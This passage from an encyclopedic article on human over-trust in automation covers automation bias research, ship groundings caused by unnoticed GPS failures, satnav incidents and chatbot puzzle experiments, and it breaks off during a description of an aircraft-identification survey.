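# Over-trust in AI by governments, militaries and the public

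## What over-trust is and why complexity makes it worse

Over-trust in a machine, also called over-reliance, means relying on it more than its accuracy at the task warrants. Psychologists and engineers first studied it in cockpits and industrial control rooms, where automatic controls had taken over most of the work and people mostly watched. Medical researchers began studying it when hospitals introduced software that interprets heart traces or warns about drug doses. Over-trust now also matters to benefit offices, armies, intelligence staffs and chatbot users. The systems they use range from simple arithmetic to modern artificial intelligence (AI).

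The definition includes the words "in the task at hand" because the same system can be reliable in one task and unreliable in another. A spelling checker may be right about nearly every word in an ordinary letter but wrong about half the words in a letter full of Welsh place names. Someone who accepts its corrections as readily in the second letter as in the first is over-trusting it in the second.

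### The terms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking information and judging for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by the psychologist Mosier and her colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

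The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a writer types "definately", the spell checker suggests "defiantly", and the writer accepts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. If the writer types "form" instead of "from", the spell checker doesn't flag it because "form" is also a word, and the writer sends the letter without rereading it.

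Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: rejecting a machine's advice even though it is likely to be better than one's own judgement. For example, someone who gets soaked once after a dry forecast may ignore forecasts from then on and go by the look of the sky. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without the bias is not necessarily averse. They may have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's accuracy in the task at hand. A walker with calibrated trust plans around tomorrow's forecast but gives little weight to one for two weeks ahead.

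Trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do, so one can occur without the other. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as poorer when it carried an AI label, but relied on it anyway. Over-trust, as defined above, concerns what people do, so it includes a radiologist following a wrong recommendation from software she thinks little of.

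Much of the software at issue is decision support, which analyses information or recommends an action while a person formally decides. In the human approval step, often called a "human in the loop", that person must confirm the recommendation before it takes effect. The protection this step gives depends heavily on verification cost, which is the time, skill and information a person needs to check whether an output is right. Anyone can check a calculator's total for three grocery items, but checking a machine translation of a contract takes someone who reads both languages and knows some law.

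### Rules, classifiers and language models

Three quite different sorts of machine sit behind the word "automation", and they go wrong in different ways.

A system of fixed rules, such as a program that works out a benefit payment from income and household size, follows steps that a programmer wrote down. If a rule is wrong, the program makes the same mistake in every case the rule covers. Someone who has the rule and the data can find the fault by redoing the calculation by hand in an afternoon.

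A statistical classifier sorts cases into categories, such as tumour or no tumour, using patterns that developers extracted from past examples. It typically returns a label and a score, but nobody can read the reason for them as they could read a written rule. It is weakest on cases unlike the examples it was built from. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article on medical uses of machine learning, describes a usually reliable classifier that is given an unfamiliar kind of input and confidently but wrongly predicts a low cancer risk. Because there is no visible sign of failure, a busy clinician has no prompt to question the prediction.

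Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on text and produce text. Their characteristic fault is to fabricate statements that read as fluently as true ones. An invented court case, for example, has a plausible name, a date and a page number. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, points out that users easily overlook such fabrications because they already tend to defer to automated aids.

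Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use military systems to argue that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another. They trace decision support from the decision trees of the 1970s, through models trained on data, to the language models that vendors now advertise for writing briefings and reports. All three are in use today, sometimes inside one product, so a finding about how people respond to cockpit alarms may not hold for chatbots.

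### How complexity gets in the way of checking

The more complex an AI system is, the longer its output tends to take to check. Someone can redo a fixed-rule calculation in minutes. Checking a classifier's verdict on a scan takes a second reading by someone about as skilled as the specialist the software was supposed to help. Checking a language model's report with sixty references means finding and reading sixty documents. At some point checking takes as much work as the original job, and from then on the machine saves time only if people don't check it.

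The main evidence that complexity matters comes from a systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017). It found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically where they were diagnosing a problem rather than watching a display, and where verification was complex. Most specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) had thought the bias appeared only when people did several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera went through 890 papers published between 1983 and 2015 and kept 40, six of them from health care, in which people could have done the task by hand and could have checked the machine. They then rated how hard each check was. They concluded that the bias is associated with mental load in general, and that multitasking is only one source of that load.

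That is an association, drawn from a literature that Lyell and Coiera call fragmented. They note that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. A later experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, comes closer to showing the mechanism. People who prescribed drugs with an alert system checked less than people without one, and when the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more errors.

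A second obstacle is that people cannot see the reasons behind an output. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than an operator, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. Then they ask the operator to make sure it decides correctly. The operator cannot follow the computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable overall. If the engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose answer to accept when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's job of checking the computer "an impossible task". She proposed making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator could follow, even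 if this made it less efficient, which few buyers of modern AI would accept.

The usual remedy now is to attach an explanation to the AI's output. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in all, and found that this mostly doesn't work. Explanations could make people like a system more without making their decisions more accurate, complicated explanations added to the mental load, and very simple ones could make misplaced reliance worse. Making people do some work helped more. In one of the reviewed studies, Buçinca and colleagues had some participants commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, and made others wait for it or ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. In another, Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked hiring recommendations more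 carefully after a warning that the AI could err, but not after a reminder that they were responsible for the decision.

The 35 studies differ a good deal in design and in what they measured, so their many participants can't be treated as the sample of one large experiment. Romeo and Conti also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. A few of the studies found no automation bias. In one of these, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, people followed an algorithm's advice mainly when it matched a stereotype they already held.

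Better machines also make errors rarer and harder to notice. Rare errors are easy to miss because people are bad at watching for them. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments from around 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a valve that tops up a leaking tank keeps the level steady, so nobody sees a trend until the tank leaks faster than the valve can fill it. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Language models do nearly the opposite, and Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible but false outputs.

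Finally, the checker gets out of practice. A skilled plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years only watching may have become a novice again. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. And they may not know the plant's current state when they have to step in. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn what it was doing, but someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no time to do this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest spending on training.

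Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, with no experiment of her own. Newer work supports her claim that skill protects a checker, but the protection was far from enough. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment by Bond and colleagues in which 30 physicians read heart traces, some with a wrong automated diagnosis attached. The wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among cardiology trainees, and from 86% to 27% among physicians without that training.

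### The accuracy paradox

People tend to miss more of a machine's errors when the machine is consistently accurate. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) demonstrated this early on. In the study, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine caught a constant share were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

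Strictly, that result is about consistency more than accuracy, since the constant group included people with a routine that was constantly poor. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested the level of reliability itself in two studies, also with simulated aircraft displays. As the system's reliability rose, participants trusted it more and monitored it less well, and their monitoring got worse with experience. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's finding that, across the research, people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

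Some of this is perfectly sensible. Suppose a check takes ten minutes. If one case in ten contains an error, a checker finds at best one error per 100 minutes of work, and if one case in fifty does, one per 500 minutes. Anybody with other duties ought to check less in the second situation. The trouble starts when checking falls off faster than the errors do. (Planting extra faults to keep people awake has its own cost. Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system.)

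### How many errors get through

A simple formula separates the machine's part from the person's:

errors that get through = machine's error rate × share of those errors the person misses

The figures in this table are invented, to show how the two parts pull against each other.

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Share the person catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
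| 10% | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| 2% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 2% | 20 | none | 20 |

An office that replaces the 10% machine with the 2% machine expects to let through 2 errors instead of 10, but that happens only if its staff stay as alert as before. If they catch half of the new machine's errors, 10 still get through. If they catch 30%, 14 get through, which is more than before even though the new machine makes a fifth as many errors.

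This paradox has a limit, because the errors that get through can never outnumber the errors the machine makes. A machine that is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases would let through fewer errors than the arrangement in the first row, even if nobody checked its output. So a falling catch rate does the most damage when a machine is reliable enough to make people less watchful but still needs them to catch its errors.

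The formula leaves out the harm done by algorithm aversion, when a checker overturns correct outputs. The machine with a 2% error rate gets 980 outputs in 1,000 right, and a checker who wrongly rejects 1% of those adds about ten mistakes. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a misspelt name counts as much as a misidentified aircraft. It doesn't show correlated error either, where many offices make the same mistake at once because they share a system.

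It also does not compare the machine with having no machine, and that comparison often favours the machine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), an earlier review centred on health care, noted that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, even though it introduces new errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians checked knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Per 1,000 readings, mistakes fell from 128 to 36, of which perhaps 17 came from trusting the AI too much, so the clinicians did much better with the software even though they over-trusted it.

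### What experiments have tested

The idea that complexity breeds over-trust combines several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. Bailey and Scerbo tested one of them directly and found that people are worse at catching a machine's failures when the monitoring task is harder. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation on which their article is based, ranks the complexity of the monitoring task among the most important influences on performance.

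A direct test of complexity had a different result. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Raban, Pont and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated system, with correct alerts, wrong alerts or none, and varied how complex the cases were. The students made errors of both commission and omission, but neither complexity nor interruptions affected these errors, contrary to what the team expected. The two results may be compatible because a patient who is harder to prescribe for does not necessarily come with an alert that is harder to check. That is a guess, but if it is right, researchers should measure the effort of verification directly, since "complexity" is only a loose stand-in for it.

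*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, tied complacency to having several tasks at once. The people in the 1993 flight simulation caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only job, however reliable the automated routine was. Lyell and Coiera found over-trust in single tasks too, but these were mostly diagnoses. Watching a dial and judging a diagnosis are probably different enough for both findings to be true, and an official who approves software recommendations is doing something much closer to diagnosis.

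All of these experiments varied the person's task, not the machine's inner complexity, so the claim that complexity makes people rely on a machine too much is an inference. Romeo and Conti note that complexity tends to lower trust, because users struggle to understand what the system is doing. It is more defensible to say that complexity takes away the means of checking the machine, so people go on relying on it whether or not they think highly of it. The long-run loss of skill is also Bainbridge's argument more than a measured result. For language models, there is direct evidence of the bias itself, including a randomised trial with physicians cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, but it does not establish that fluency is the cause. To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers would have to give people the same wrong advice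 from a simple system and a complex one, keep accuracy and the effort of checking equal, and count the errors people miss.

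## Ships and drivers that followed a wrong position

People can over-trust a machine even when checking it is easy. In June 1995 the officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty could have found out they were off course by comparing two instruments in the same room. They didn't, and the ship ran onto a sandbank off Massachusetts with 1,509 people on board. None of the ship's equipment was AI; its receiver and autopilot followed fixed rules.

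### The Royal Majesty

In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to a loose cable. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June, steering by GPS. Within about an hour, the GPS antenna cable, which ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, came away from its connector. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its last known position and the readings of its speed log and compass. This method does not account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways.

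The receiver did give a warning. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch alarm, and showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm it supported. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the company that made the autopilot had not programmed it to read that mark.

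The officers relied instead on the autopilot, which kept its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. That alarm had usually gone off when satellite reception was poor. This time the receiver was also dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log, so the two positions continued to agree while the wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot. When the ship grounded, it was 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought it was. The NTSB wrote that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, though the times it gave put the grounding about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal.

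The officers missed the switch to dead reckoning because no alarm prompted them to look, which was an error of omission. The hourly plotting was closer to an error of commission. The master had told his officers to mark the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, apparently as a check, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart could only match the screen. They must have read the numbers dozens of times without noticing the letters "DR" beside them. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of lapse.

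As the ship neared land, there were more signs that the position on the display was wrong. At about 6.45 p.m. on 10 June the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. Glare on the water kept him from seeing the object itself, and he took it for the buoy because the display had the ship on its planned track. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. This was a clear error of commission, and he passed the mistake on to the master, who had asked about the buoy three times.

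The second officer took over at eight. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and normally out of sight from the shipping lanes. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. This was another error of omission, since the display still gave him no reason to act. He never saw the second buoy in the lanes, but told the master that he had when asked. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick the buoy up. He made an error of commission by reporting what the display implied instead of what he had seen, but he also lied to his captain, which over-trust only partly explains.

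At about 10.20 the ship lurched. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar, set it to a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The radar in use had been set to 6 miles. The ship grounded before the helmsman could turn it.

The check that would have prevented the grounding took a few seconds, and the crew had other ways to catch the error. Loran-C, an older system that used radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at five and six o'clock and found them a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship was. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The depth alarm was on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual three metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

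According to the NTSB, nobody checked because the system had worked for three and a half years and the officers may have decided they no longer needed a second source. In its words, they were "sailing the map display". That fits the experiments in which people monitored a system less well as it became more reliable, though the NTSB could only infer what the officers had been thinking. The autopilot's maker had warned in its manual that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

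The NTSB named over-reliance as only one of the probable causes. It also blamed the cruise line's inadequate training of its officers, the design of the bridge equipment and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had learned the system on the job in three weeks. Nobody was hurt and no oil spilled. Repairs cost about $2 million and the cruise line lost about $5 million in revenue.

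### A louder alarm, and the same mistake

After the accident, the NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until somebody silences them. On 22 October 2023, the crew of the ferry Marco Polo silenced many alarms. According to the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the ship was sailing from Trelleborg to Karlshamn in southern Sweden at two in the morning when one of its two GPS receivers reached a date that its old software could not handle and jumped back to March 2004. The electronic chart rejected the receiver's signal and switched to dead reckoning.

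Alarms sounded on several systems for about ten minutes while one officer was handing over to another. The outgoing officer knew the GPS receiver had lost its signal and assumed his colleague knew too, but the colleague thought the problem affected only one of the radars. A second GPS receiver was working, and a switch at the chart table would have connected it.

In fog, the ferry went through the shallow sound west of the island of Hanö instead of passing east of it. At 5.13 it struck a shoal, shook for some 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9, then slid off into deeper water. The master came up and could get no explanation for the shaking, as the electronic chart showed the ship on its planned route. The crew logged the vibrations with the false position. The master then took over the navigation and set a new course for the harbour from the position on the chart. Following that course,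 the ferry ran hard aground eleven minutes after the first grounding.

A warning is not enough, then, if the person who hears it has a harmless explanation for it and the display still looks normal. Between 49 and 81 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked and damaged nature reserves along the coast, a much worse spill than anything off Nantucket.

### Jammed and falsified signals

Those two receivers failed by accident, but attackers can also jam the signals with noise or spoof them, which means replacing them with counterfeits. Spoofing is worse for an officer who trusts the display, because the receiver treats the false signal as genuine.

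The best-known recent case is the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground near the Eliza Shoals off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. A day earlier, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which collects reports from merchant ships, had warned of interference in the Red Sea lasting several hours, according to India Seatrade News. Windward, a maritime data company, thought the likely cause was spoofing, the sending of fake signals, according to Schuler's *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (2025). Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, blamed "jamming" in Schuler's *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025), but went on to describe spoofing. The ship's owner, MSC, had not publicly confirmed either cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

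These conclusions come from companies that sell tracking services, and they are based on the positions the ship broadcast. Before the Antonia grounded, those positions jumped about wildly, and one was some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). On this data alone, spoofing is probable but over-trust is only possible, since no officer would believe that his ship was so far inland. To show over-trust, an investigator would need the bridge recordings and the officers' testimony to establish that the crew steered by a false position that looked plausible.

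Windward put the average false jump in a ship's position at 6,300 km in the first quarter of 2025, up from 600 km in the previous quarter. A jump that large is obvious, unlike the Royal Majesty's slow drift. In September 2025, MSCIO noted in its *ATALANTA WEEKLY REPORT 05 SEP 11 SEP* (2025) that reports of satellite disruption had fallen over three weeks, but urged ships' masters not to trust the low numbers.

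### Drivers

Car navigation is a different problem, because the device usually has the position right. In *Understanding “Death by GPS”* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues made the first systematic study of serious incidents involving satnavs and map apps. They asked several police departments and national agencies for records, but none kept any, so they used news reports instead, a method borrowed from public health. They searched a newspaper database for English-language stories published since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and repeat accounts of the same event left 158 incidents. Two researchers trained in both geography and computer science then sorted these by type, severity and cause.

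| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 |
| Vehicle stranded or stuck | 31 |
| Long detour, such as to the wrong town | 25 |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 |
| Trespass | 5 |

Fifty-two people died, but not all of those deaths were due to over-trust. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. One driver, who was distracted rather than misled by the device, killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

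The causes show over-trust more clearly. Lin and colleagues could assign a technical cause in about 120 incidents, and in 64 of these the map had missing or wrong information about the road, such as its surface, its width or the height of a bridge. They found no errors in the satellite position, although they suspected that in a few cases the software had "snapped" a car on a railway line to the road beside it. Typically the device located the car correctly, but its map did not show that the road ahead was a dirt track. A driver who follows the directions onto that road makes an error of commission. A lorry driver who hits a low bridge because the device gave no height warning also makes an error of omission.

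Of the drivers the researchers could classify, 78% were strangers to the area. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." The figure partly reflects that people use navigation more when they are away from home. But visitors also lack local knowledge, such as which shortcuts flood, and have only the screen and the view through the windscreen to guide them. In the worst case of this kind, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada and ended up on a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

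News stories can show that such incidents happen and roughly how, but not how often. Reporters prefer deaths and oddities, so the share of fatal incidents is probably too high, and the same preference may explain why single-vehicle crashes made up 57% of the crashes in the sample but 15% in American police data. On the other hand, some fatal crashes may be missing, because when a driver dies alone nobody may ever learn that a device was involved. Nearly all the stories came from five English-speaking countries. Above all, the sample contains no uneventful journeys and no drivers with paper maps, so it can't show how often navigation devices fail or whether they make driving more or less dangerous. Lin and colleagues thought the devices had probably also saved many lives.

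### What keeps these errors contained

A wrong position mostly endangers the people in the vehicle and those nearby, though the underlying fault may be far more widespread. Swedish investigators heard of several other ships whose receivers had the same date problem as the Marco Polo's. In the Swiss town of Herisau, cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck on the same closed gravel road, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation in *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. But the accidents happen separately, so drivers and captains can learn from earlier ones.

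Drivers and crews can also see evidence that does not come from the device. A "no entry" sign or a line of breakers takes no special skill to recognise, and such evidence usually appears within hours. The open sea is an exception, which is why the Royal Majesty could drift off course for more than a day with nothing in view to contradict the screen. Apart from the letters on the receiver, all the cues that the officers explained away came in the last four hours.

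People can explain away even a collision with the seabed, as the Marco Polo's master did, so it helps if somebody outside the ship can check its position against a different source. In both accidents, other people knew where the ship was before its officers did. Nearly two hours before the Royal Majesty grounded, fishermen radioed a cruise ship at a position well west of the shipping lanes. They sounded no alarm and spoke mostly Portuguese among themselves, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer had not responded. An hour after the Marco Polo grounded for the second time, its master told the Swedish rescue centre that he was drifting in 30 metres of water, too deep to anchor. The operator could see the ship's true track, which the working GPS receiver had been broadcasting all night, and suggested that it was on a shoal, but the master didn't accept this. He realised he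 was aground only when the centre rang back, about 25 minutes after the first call had begun, and asked him to plot his position on a paper chart.

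## Experiments on people given wrong advice by a machine

Experimenters decide when the machine is wrong and who gets to use it, so they can find out what people would have done without it, which investigators can only guess after an accident. In recent experiments, members of the public solved puzzles with a chatbot, and civilians and army cadets identified aircraft.

### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

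In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school in Philadelphia tested how readily people accept wrong answers from a chatbot. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all, giving each participant seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone can check an answer like this with a few seconds of arithmetic.

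The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, and appeared on the same page as the puzzle. A hidden instruction made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Participants could consult or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is an error of commission. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both figures include puzzles on which they never opened it.

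The 79.8% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. This is a drop of about 14 points, averaged over all the puzzles for which the chatbot had a wrong answer. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, accuracy fell by about 27 points when they did. This estimate is rough because people may have turned to the chatbot mainly on the puzzles they found hardest.

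Across the three experiments, people mostly did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time than with no chatbot. The exception was a group that received money for right answers and heard after each puzzle whether they had solved it. (In the second and third experiments everyone had the chatbot except on one puzzle, so the figures for working alone come from that puzzle.)

| Experiment | Puzzles solved alone | Puzzles solved with the chatbot |
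|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

In the first experiment, right advice raised people's scores by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered them by about 14. At those rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong on about 64% of the puzzles before people did better without it. With pay and feedback, people solved many more puzzles unaided, and the break-even point fell to about 47%. So the better people are at a task, the fewer mistakes a machine can make before its advice does more harm than good.

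The chatbot also made people more confident. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. The average was 77 with the chatbot and 65 without it, and it was not significantly lower among people who had seen more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants gave a rating after each puzzle. They were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so a supervisor who asked how sure they were would have learned little about whether it had misled them. Higher confidence still went with somewhat better accuracy, as a rating ten points higher went with 22% better odds of being right.

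### Hurry, money and feedback

In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made no real difference to how often people who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers, which was 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Those under the limit accepted fewer of its right answers, 67.4% instead of 80.3%, perhaps because some ran out of time. They were also less likely to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

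Participants who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right, even though they were under time pressure. People working alone with unlimited time solved 46.9%. When the chatbot was wrong, the same participants solved only 12.1%. The 170 participants who used it once or never did about as well as people who had no chatbot.

Pay and feedback made people much better at telling the chatbot's good advice from bad, as calibrated trust requires. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had solved each puzzle. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they solved 45.5% of the puzzles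 on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% alone.

Everyone in that group got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. This matters outside the laboratory because employers can reward accuracy but can seldom tell people immediately whether they were right. An official who approves a benefit decision, for example, may hear nothing more about it for months. Feedback may also have revealed that the chatbot was unreliable, since anyone who copied a wrong answer and then learned it was wrong had reason to doubt the chatbot on later puzzles.

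In the first experiment, participants who said they trusted AI were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking solved more of the puzzles the chatbot got wrong, partly because they used it less.

### Whether people "surrender"

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of the work to a machine, such as a calculator, but keep thinking. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave's theory adds AI as a System 3, outside the head, which can support or replace the other two.

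The experiments are better evidence for the behaviour than for this account of what goes on in people's minds, because Shaw and Nave did not observe how hard anyone thought. They looked at cases where someone consulted the chatbot about a puzzle and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases people gave the chatbot's answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7% people rejected its answer and found the right one, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but still went wrong. This rule counts someone as having surrendered even if they puzzled over the bat and ball for two minutes and arrived at the wrong answer, 10 cents, before asking the chatbot and finding that it agreed.

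The participants also had some reason to trust the chatbot. Models like GPT-4o usually solve well-known puzzles of this type, and Shaw and Nave had secretly tampered with this chatbot. The researchers accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The participants did over-trust the chatbot by the definition used, because they accepted about four in five of its wrong answers when it was right only half the time. But they couldn't have known its accuracy at the start. A stronger criticism is that so many of them accepted a mistake that a little arithmetic would have exposed.

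Shaw and Nave released the work as a preprint, and they tested only one kind of puzzle in a single sitting. They say that people who use AI every day may learn when to doubt it. Those users may also learn to stop checking it, as the officers of the Royal Majesty seem to have done after three and a half years with a reliable system.

### What people report about their own checking

Surveys cover ordinary work and reach far more people than experiments do. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Of the employees, 66% said they relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. The accounting and consulting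 firm KPMG partly funded the researchers, who are at the University of Melbourne.

Over half of the respondents were also wary of trusting AI, and employees gave similar answers about AI at work. Many people must therefore be relying on output from systems they say they don't trust, like the radiologists who followed AI advice even though they rated it as poor.

The figure on unchecked output is weaker evidence than an experiment because it relies on people reporting a lapse they may not have noticed. The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted their position every hour, and in a survey they would probably have said that they checked it. People may also be embarrassed to admit that they don't check. More than half of the employees said they avoided revealing their use of AI at work, so some may have overstated how much they check its output.

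The figure also doesn't measure over-trust. Sending an AI-written thank-you note and signing an AI-written contract without checking them both count as relying on unchecked output, but only the second carries much risk. The figure doesn't distinguish people who did this once from people who do it daily. Nobody compared the output with the truth, so the survey can't show how often the AI was wrong or whether a check would have caught the error. It does show that people in many countries report using AI output without checking it, which an experiment on puzzles can't establish.

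### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that gave a simplified military task to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults living in cities.

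Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and were told whether they were right, and then ten test rounds. In the test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at each aircraft, which was partly hidden. The last five rounds were harder than the first five, and in some of them one of the three features was completely hidden.

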